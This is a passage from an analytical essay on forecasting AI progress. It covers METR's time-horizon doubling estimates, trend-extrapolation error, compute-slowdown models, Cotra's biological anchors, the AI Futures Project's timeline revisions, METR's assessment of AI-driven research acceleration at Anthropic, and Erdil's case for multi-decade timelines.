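The estimates also become less certain as fewer test tasks remain that AI models can't do. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more for recent models. METR (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

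### From seven months to less than four

METR originally estimated that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and published new estimates. According to *METR Time Horizons*, growth rose from about 3.3 times a year to about 10 times, which means a doubling about every 3.6 months.

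*METR Time Horizons* also predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers could not keep increasing the share of their computing budgets spent on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. METR's next update gave no sign of this slowdown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

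The November update also included tasks that require judgement, and AI did much worse on those. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations of AI for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

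These results fit the way developers train AI. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, as it can in programming and mathematics. It is harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, since nobody may know for a year whether it was good. The research group Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, and there is no comparable record to extrapolate for tasks that need judgement.

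### Extending the line

If the time horizon doubles every *D* months, the wait for a longer horizon is

months = D × log₂(target / present).

METR measured an 80% time horizon of about three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026. A work-month of 167 hours is 56 times as long, or 5.8 doublings away. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 9.4 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Wait for a work-month | Wait for a work-year |
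|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 21 months (early 2028) | 34 months (early 2029) |
| 7 months | 41 months (late 2029) | 66 months (late 2031) |

LEAP's experts expected a time horizon of eight hours in 2030. The trend would reach that length in October 2026 at the faster rate and in early 2027 at the slower one.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* does a similar calculation for the 50% horizon, which reaches one work-month at the end of 2027 if it doubles every four months, or at the end of 2029 if it doubles every seven. The post compares a work-month task to a new employee's first project. It advises against extending the trend lines much further, because AI could by then be automating much of AI research, which would speed up progress, while limits on computing power might slow it around 2030.

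An error in the starting point shifts the forecast dates only slightly. If METR's figures were ten times too high, the true trend line would be 3.3 doublings behind, and every date would come about one year later at the faster doubling rate or two years later at the slower one.

An error in the rate is much worse, and over 25 years it makes the trend line useless for forecasting. The horizon would double 83 times in that period at the faster rate and 43 times at the slower, and the difference of 40 doublings is a factor of more than a trillion. Even the slower rate gives a horizon of about 12 billion work-years in 2051, which has no practical meaning because nobody could time a person doing such a task.

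*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to the time-horizon data. It finds that they describe the past about equally well but disagree strongly about the future, so more careful curve-fitting doesn't settle how to extend the trend.

### How trend forecasts err

Older technologies have longer records, which can be used to check how well extrapolation has worked. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered the past costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. For each past date, they extended the trend from the previous few years and compared the forecast with what happened.

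They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks are permanent. A forecaster who looks τ years ahead, using *m* past yearly changes, will miss τ future shocks. If each shock has a variance of 1, together they add τ to the expected squared error. The forecaster has also estimated the yearly rate from *m* noisy changes, so the estimate has a variance of 1/*m*. After τ years the error in the rate has multiplied by τ, which adds τ²/*m*. The full formula is

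expected squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

in units of the estimated variance of a single year's shock. The fraction at the front allows for the fact that the forecaster has to estimate the size of the shocks too.

| Years of data | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 × (5 + 5) = 20 | 2 × (25 + 125) = 300 |
| 20 | 1.12 × (5 + 1.25) = 7.0 | 1.12 × (25 + 31.25) = 63 |

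The typical error is the square root of these numbers. With five years of data, it is about 4.5 times a typical yearly shock for a forecast five years ahead and 17 times for one 25 years ahead. With twenty years of data, it is 2.6 and 7.9 times. Most of the 25-year error in the top row (125 of the 150) comes from not knowing the rate, the same problem as not knowing whether AI's doubling time is 3.6 months or seven. METR's record covers about seven years, so it is much closer to the top row than the bottom one.

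The formula is too optimistic, because the squared errors Farmer and Lafond observed were about twice as large as it predicts. Cost changes tend to persist from one year to the next, so shocks cancel out less than they would if they were independent. When the researchers allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. They tested forecasts only up to 20 years ahead, so applying the formula to 25 years is an extrapolation. In the longer forecasts, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend.

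Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. On average, the typical yearly shock was 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. A seven-month doubling time is a rate of 1.19 a year, faster than any technology in their collection (the fastest, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84). If the relationship still held at that speed, a five-year forecast from five years of data would typically be too high or too low by a factor of 60. That is almost six doublings, about the difference between three hours and a month of full-time work. This is only a rough guide, because test results may well behave differently from costs.

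Farmer and Lafond's results also help in choosing how much of METR's data to use. Their forecast errors shrank as they used more years of data, up to the 16 they could test properly, which supports using the seven-month rate from the whole record. But they note that a shorter record can be better if the underlying rate has changed. METR's 2026 updates suggest that it has, and anyone who had relied on the seven-month rate since 2024 would have underestimated progress. A forecaster looking two years ahead can reasonably favour the recent rate. One looking ten years ahead has reason to distrust both rates, because the rate has already changed once.

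### What happens if computing power grows more slowly

A trend line does not show what causes the growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that computing power (compute) causes it and work out what would happen if compute grew more slowly.

In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of the algorithms *A*, so a better algorithm is equivalent to a bigger computer. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute *E*:

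Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

The constant *b* is positive, and a larger *b* means new ideas become harder to find more quickly. The number of researchers doesn't appear in the second equation because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is what limits progress. This assumption rules out a runaway process in which AI systems improve their own algorithms without needing more compute.

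If 1% more *A* × *C* lengthens the time horizon by γ%, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to E^λ / A^b. That ratio is steady only when its top and bottom grow equally fast, so the growth of *A* settles at λ/b times the growth of *E*. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at a rate *g*, the result is

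growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/b) × g.

Both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ, the ratio of their growth rates, must have been roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon, which would then double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute grows at nearly its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. On that projection, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

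A slowdown in growth delays distant milestones more than near ones. If the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months at the start of 2028, a milestone two doublings away at that point arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings at the slower rate to reach the same task length.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use the same algorithms, so their differences should come mainly from compute. Time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic scales was close to a straight line, with similar slopes in both families. But the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive.

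The model explains the later acceleration less well. If the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute, then halving the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 should have required compute to grow about twice as fast. If compute did not accelerate that much, something outside the model contributed, most likely AI's help with research. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found this help had roughly doubled the pace of progress there, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

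Epoch AI gives a separate reason to expect compute growth to slow, because larger projects take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre for hundreds of thousands usually takes one or two years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result.

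These delays matter because investors don't know whether the next expansion will be profitable. Epoch AI expects them to expand compute about tenfold, then wait to see what the resulting products earn before committing to the next step. Because the delays lengthen, each round takes longer than the one before. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing at past rates, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI expects the lengthening delays to push that date to around 2035.

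The size of this effect is very uncertain. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch AI estimates eight months per tenfold increase but says that four months is plausible. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and investors might not wait for each round of returns if better benchmarks let them predict what an AI model will earn. The largest training runs also wouldn't have to slow down immediately, because a company can give them a bigger share of the compute it already has. Epoch AI thought this could sustain fivefold yearly growth in training compute for another one or two years.

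AI progress had not visibly slowed by November 2026. OpenAI tracks it with an internal version of Epoch AI's general index of AI capability. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version since August 2025, while Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The figures come from different versions of the index and overlapping periods, so the difference is only weak evidence that progress has sped up.

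### Whether task length measures difficulty

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of task length (the time a human needs) adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 26 AI models' results, instead letting difficulty rise with task length in whatever way best fitted the data. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. An AI model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

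Their version predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's method did on all 12 of their measures, though not always by a clear margin. The largest changes were to AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are now old. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, because the fitting doesn't use release dates. They also calculated an ability score for each AI model that did not have to be expressed in hours. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. The chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability at software tasks even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

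This is more reassuring about the past than about the future. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason that task difficulty must keep rising steadily with task length beyond the range METR had tested. If difficulty barely rises between 30 hours and a work-month, AI could cross that gap with little improvement, but if it rises steeply, the time-horizon trend could stall even as AI keeps getting better. The November update added much longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes the human completion times for them as estimates, so they don't fully settle the question.

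The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for differences between testers, for failed attempts, and for tasks that no tester completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were more sensitive. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

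The doubling time is more reliable because an error that affects all tasks equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves a forecast date by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower. A 10% error in the doubling time also matters little over two years. Over 25 years, however, making a 3.6-month doubling time 10% longer removes more than seven doublings, which lowers the forecast by a factor of nearly 200.

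ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled testers. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than if ordinary testers had done them. METR would then have underestimated the horizons of recent AI models more than those of older ones, and true growth would be faster than the chart suggests.

### Benchmark tasks and real research

Witkin makes a more basic objection in *Against the METR graph*, that METR's tasks are too unlike real work, and its human testers too few and unrepresentative, for the results to mean much. METR acknowledges several of these differences from real work. Its tasks don't involve other agents, few of them punish mistakes, and a program must be able to score the answers. Automatic scoring can make AI look more useful than it is. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that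 pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam tries to measure the gap using records of how AI performs on research tasks inside two AI companies. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons he infers from benchmarks for the same AI are 33 and 41 times as long. He says the gap is widening, because the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicted.

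Naam derives his benchmark figures from Epoch AI's index, not from METR measurements, counting every five points on the index as one doubling of the time horizon. The two companies' records also concern specialists' work, whereas METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If experts are ten times faster, the gaps shrink to about threefold and fourfold, which the faster trend would cover in six or seven months. Without that adjustment, a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months at the faster rate.

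A widening gap would be more serious, because real work would then have a longer doubling time than METR's tasks. The evidence for this depends heavily on the choice of 80%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length in March and October. Placing each range at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's kind of curve through the two points gives rough horizons for each month:

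| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. This is the flattening METR warned about, in which better results on long tasks tilt the curve and keep its 80% point low. The difference may also be real, with AI becoming capable of longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The two task ranges can't show which explanation is right, because both 80% figures are far below the shortest task in either range.

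OpenAI's staff also chose which tasks to give the AI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports the company's warning that staff may have changed their choices as the AI improved. Success rates would understate the improvement if staff began to hand over harder tasks of the same length, but overstate it if they learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

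If these two rates continued, AI would be able to do a work-month of real research with 50% success in 2029, but with 80% success only in about 2041. Seven months of data from one company can't support either date, but the twelve-year gap shows how much a forecast can depend on the chosen success rate.

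## Two timeline models and the near-term inputs that move them

Timeline models forecast when AI will reach a milestone. A trend line alone can't give that date, because it doesn't show how much growth the milestone requires. The forecaster therefore estimates which inputs are needed, how much of each, and how fast they are growing, then calculates when there will be enough. Ajeya Cotra built a well-known early timeline model in 2020. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a newer one in December 2025 and revised its forecasts three times over the following year.

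### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra wrote her model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It estimates when someone could afford the computation to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The hardest input to estimate is how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra looked to biology for comparisons, or "anchors". By a common estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. The evolution of animal brains took roughly 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra weighted these and several anchors in between to produce one very broad probability distribution.

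Three other inputs determine when anyone can pay for that much computation. They are the price of hardware, the most that a developer will spend on one training run, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed. Training becomes affordable when

spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ operations required.

Suppose spending doubles every two years, operations per dollar double every two and a half years, and algorithms improve by 30% a year. The left side then grows about 2.4-fold each year, and a millionfold increase takes 16 years. If algorithms instead improve by 200% a year, a threefold gain, the left side grows 5.6-fold each year and the same increase takes 8 years.

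The choice of anchor matters even more. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, a gap that takes 44 years to close at the slower rate and 23 at the faster. No result in the following few years was likely to show where in that range the true requirement lies, so Cotra weighted the anchors mostly by judgement.

Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, keeps Cotra's distribution for the computation required and takes some of the other inputs from superforecasters' forecasts in a 2022 tournament.

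| Chance that the required computation is affordable by | Cotra's inputs (2020) | Superforecasters' inputs (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date for transformative AI is about 2080, three decades later than the median Cotra gave in 2020. Both columns use the same computation requirement, so the whole difference comes from how quickly people expected that computation to become affordable.

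The superforecasters' own forecast for transformative AI was much lower than the 20%. With their inputs, the model gives roughly 35% by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly after the tournament, their median was 3.8%. Part of this gap comes from the definition, because the direct question required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. But the gap is so large that many of them probably also rejected Cotra's estimate of the requirement, or doubted that affordable computation would be enough.

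Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices have been close so far, so the superforecasters look too pessimistic in expecting computation to become affordable more slowly. Her forecast of algorithmic progress was much too low. She expected about 30% a year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, but the actual figure has been around 200%. Over ten years, that error compounds to a factor of about 4,300, or nine extra years of progress at the slower combined rate in the example above.

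This is a simple case of sensitive dependence. Cotra had stated the rate separately, so people could find and correct the error without waiting for 2050. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over programming and then goes on to superintelligence during 2027. Its forecasts use three milestones:

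- An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

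An AI counts as an Automated Coder if a company would rather lose its engineers than the AI. The AI doesn't have to work without people, so a company could have an Automated Coder and still employ every one of its engineers. No company is likely to test this by giving up one or the other, so someone will have to judge whether the milestone has been reached.

In the project's original model, a forecaster sets the time horizon that AI needs to count as an Automated Coder. The model converts that horizon into an amount of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Unlike the model by Whitfill and colleagues, it also includes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

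### Three revisions before November 2026

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) initially put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

Events were also running behind the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts noted that AI's speed-up of research work was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. A reply pointed out that the revenue of leading AI companies had since overtaken the scenario's forecast.

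*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had published a revised version of its time-horizon data, and newly tested AI models had continued the faster trend. Both forecasters shortened the doubling time they used from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

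A simple exponential shows roughly how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. The longest 80% horizon that month was about 1.5 hours, which is 12 doublings short of three work-years (6,000 hours). Those doublings take 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the target to one work-year removes 1.6 doublings and brings the wait down to about 42 months. The faster rate therefore saves 18 months and the lower target another 6. (His actual forecast moved by less and gave earlier dates, because the project expects later doublings to come faster.)

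METR's measurements support the change in the doubling time. The lower target is harder to defend, because Kokotajlo changed it after being impressed by one AI model, Claude Opus 4.6. It may well be a better estimate, but a forecaster who can adjust both the target and the doubling time can reach almost any date.

By August, the forecasters had concluded that time horizons were a poor way to define the target. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two alternatives. One extrapolates revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In a simple version, the uplift minus one doubles every *D* months, so

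months = D × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months, and a required uplift of 20. This gives 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, and an Automated Coder in May 2028. The answer depends heavily on the present uplift, for which the evidence is very mixed:

| Source of the estimate | Uplift now | Wait, if the excess doubles every 5 months |
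|---|---|---|
| Low end of a METR study | 1.04 | 44 months (spring 2030) |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2 | 21 months (May 2028) |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | 13 months (autumn 2027) |

METR thought its figure was too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. The survey's figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold uplift to mean that AI is as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. The article calls an uplift that large very unlikely, but says that believing in it would radically shorten the author's timelines.

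Time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is only modest support, because the same three people chose the target level for each measure. They also remained far apart in their overall forecasts, even though they shared a model and had access to the same data:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
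|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates are conditional on AI companies going as fast as is technically feasible.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The next revision came mainly from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, and about fifteen interviews with employees.

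In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

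That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. This figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was.

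METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

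Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepts that this makes the study harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster too. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

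Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, considers its findings alarming. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that Anthropic appears to have crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress doubles for reasons plausibly connected to AI. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Six years earlier, her median forecast for transformative AI was 2050.

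### Keeping only the runs that match

Five days after METR's study, the AI Futures Project published its response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. (METR's central measurement was 1.9, and taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives 1.72.) In August, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the project's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

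The project's model runs many simulations, each with its own values for uncertain quantities. To account for METR's finding, the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

This filtering is a form of Bayesian updating. In a smaller example, a forecaster considers three paths for AI progress and then observes a large speed-up.

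| Path | Probability before | Chance of the speed-up on this path | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Steady | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Fast | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The products add up to 0.11, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Filtering simulated runs gives the same result by counting. Out of 1,000 runs, 500 are slow, 400 are steady and 100 are fast. The speed-up appears in 10 of the slow runs, 40 of the steady runs and 60 of the fast runs, so fast runs make up 60 of the 110 that the filter keeps. After one observation, and without making any mistake, the forecaster has gone from thinking the fast path unlikely to thinking it more likely than not.

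The project then added a second condition, that the speed-up had been 1.2 times in May. This made the dates later because most of the runs that met the first condition had been rising even faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, which already sounds very fast, and the new condition removed those runs. A run that goes from 1.2 to 1.7 increases its extra speed (the amount above 1) 3.5-fold, while one that goes from 1.05 to 1.7 increases it 14-fold. If each run repeats its growth over the next six months, the first reaches a speed-up of about 3.5 and the second nearly 11.

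In the toy example, suppose that 30% of the surviving slow runs, 40% of the steady ones and 15% of the fast ones also match a figure for May. That leaves 3, 16 and 9 runs. The steady path now has a 57% chance, and the fast path has fallen from 55% to 32%. Only 28 of the original 1,000 runs remain, so a few unusual ones can change the result substantially.

The result also depends on the quality of the evidence used. Applying METR's 80% to its range of 1.3 to 3 gives a speed-up from AI of between 1.24 and 2.6. The estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models gives 1.32. That is close to the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A filter set at 1.7 would exclude an estimate this low.

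The toy example can also account for doubt about the study itself. If there is a 10% chance that the researchers would have reported a large speed-up regardless of the truth, the final probabilities become 0.30, 0.38 and 0.32. The fast path is still three times as likely as before, but it is no longer the most likely. The redactions are most harmful here because they leave readers little basis for choosing between 10% and, say, 2%.

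Another problem is that the simulated futures all come from a model that had just made a poor forecast. Lifland and colleagues took the outcome, which had a chance below 4%, as a sign that something in the model was wrong, though events that unlikely do sometimes happen. They looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. Filtering can find the model's best runs, but it can't add a mechanism that the model lacks. In the typical surviving run, AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to pursue, already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. If real AI's research taste was not that good by then, those runs reached the right speed-up for the wrong reason, and their dates deserve little trust.

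The project therefore didn't rely on the filtered model alone. It also tried several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
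| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These methods are less independent than they look, because they draw heavily on data from Anthropic. After considering them all, every forecaster on the team expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz takes METR's findings seriously but does not go as far, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and he also thinks they should have changed their forecasts sooner. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 for its overall acceleration with its Haiku 5.5 model, so METR's 1.9 was not a large change. METR added an outside check and an estimate of how much of the acceleration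 came from AI. Those are useful, but it is odd that they shifted Lifland's median by about three years.

### The case for decades

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published by Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and a 30% chance that this happens within ten years. He is not especially sceptical about AI, and disagrees with the AI Futures Project mostly about which trends matter and whether AI research can be self-reinforcing.

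Erdil prefers to extrapolate revenue. He estimates that people who could work remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, so AI that replaced them all might bring in a similar amount. When he wrote, the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue was on track to reach that level in seven or eight years if its growth continued. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

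Even a gradual slowdown delays the date considerably. In Erdil's preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling of revenue. If the first doubling takes one year, the seventh takes more than eight, and all seven take 26 years instead of 7.

So far, the slowdown has not appeared in the revenue of AI companies. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total accelerated largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. This effect will end once Anthropic makes up most of the total.

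Erdil's second argument is about the computing power needed to run AI, whereas Cotra's model was about the power needed to train it. He expects AI to need at least as much computation as the human brains it replaces, because AI's advantage shrinks on tasks evolution made people good at. He notes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but less than ten times faster at research tasks with many steps. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the world's brains perform about 10²⁵ in total. NVIDIA's data-centre chips had reached a combined total of about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second by late 2024. Erdil calculates that spending $10 trillion a year could buy ten times the brains' total in about 20 years.

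The argument over feedback from AI research is the most important, because very short timelines depend on it. Erdil gives three reasons to doubt that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. A researcher's job includes much messy work besides writing code and interpreting results. Progress also depends on data and on computing power for experiments, so a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Many algorithmic improvements work only at large scale, so developers may not find them without more hardware. He admits that these arguments "are not very strong", and gives about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress will accelerate tenfold within a decade while the stock of computing power no more than doubles.

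METR's findings count against part of Erdil's view. He did not expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right, it accelerated at Anthropic in 2026, when humans still did most of the economy's work. But a doubling is much less than a tenfold acceleration, and METR measured it on well-specified tasks, whereas Erdil's doubts concern messy ones. The staff polls also give his view some support, because if employees were close to 12 times as productive while progress only doubled, something other than their labour was limiting progress.

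METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. This would be a strong reply to Erdil if METR were sure of it, but METR has little confidence in the conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Naam found a gap between benchmarks and real research, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because hardly any of his data came from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail.

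Erdil wrote his essay in April 2025, so it isn't a response to any of this evidence. He has since left Epoch AI and helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In describing a crucial difference between Mechanize and Lifland, Epoch AI later wrote that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, if they think benchmark scores are weak evidence of what work AI can do. Someone with this view should change their forecast dates only a little when scores on an index grow 1.9 times as fast.

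### When a large revision is learning

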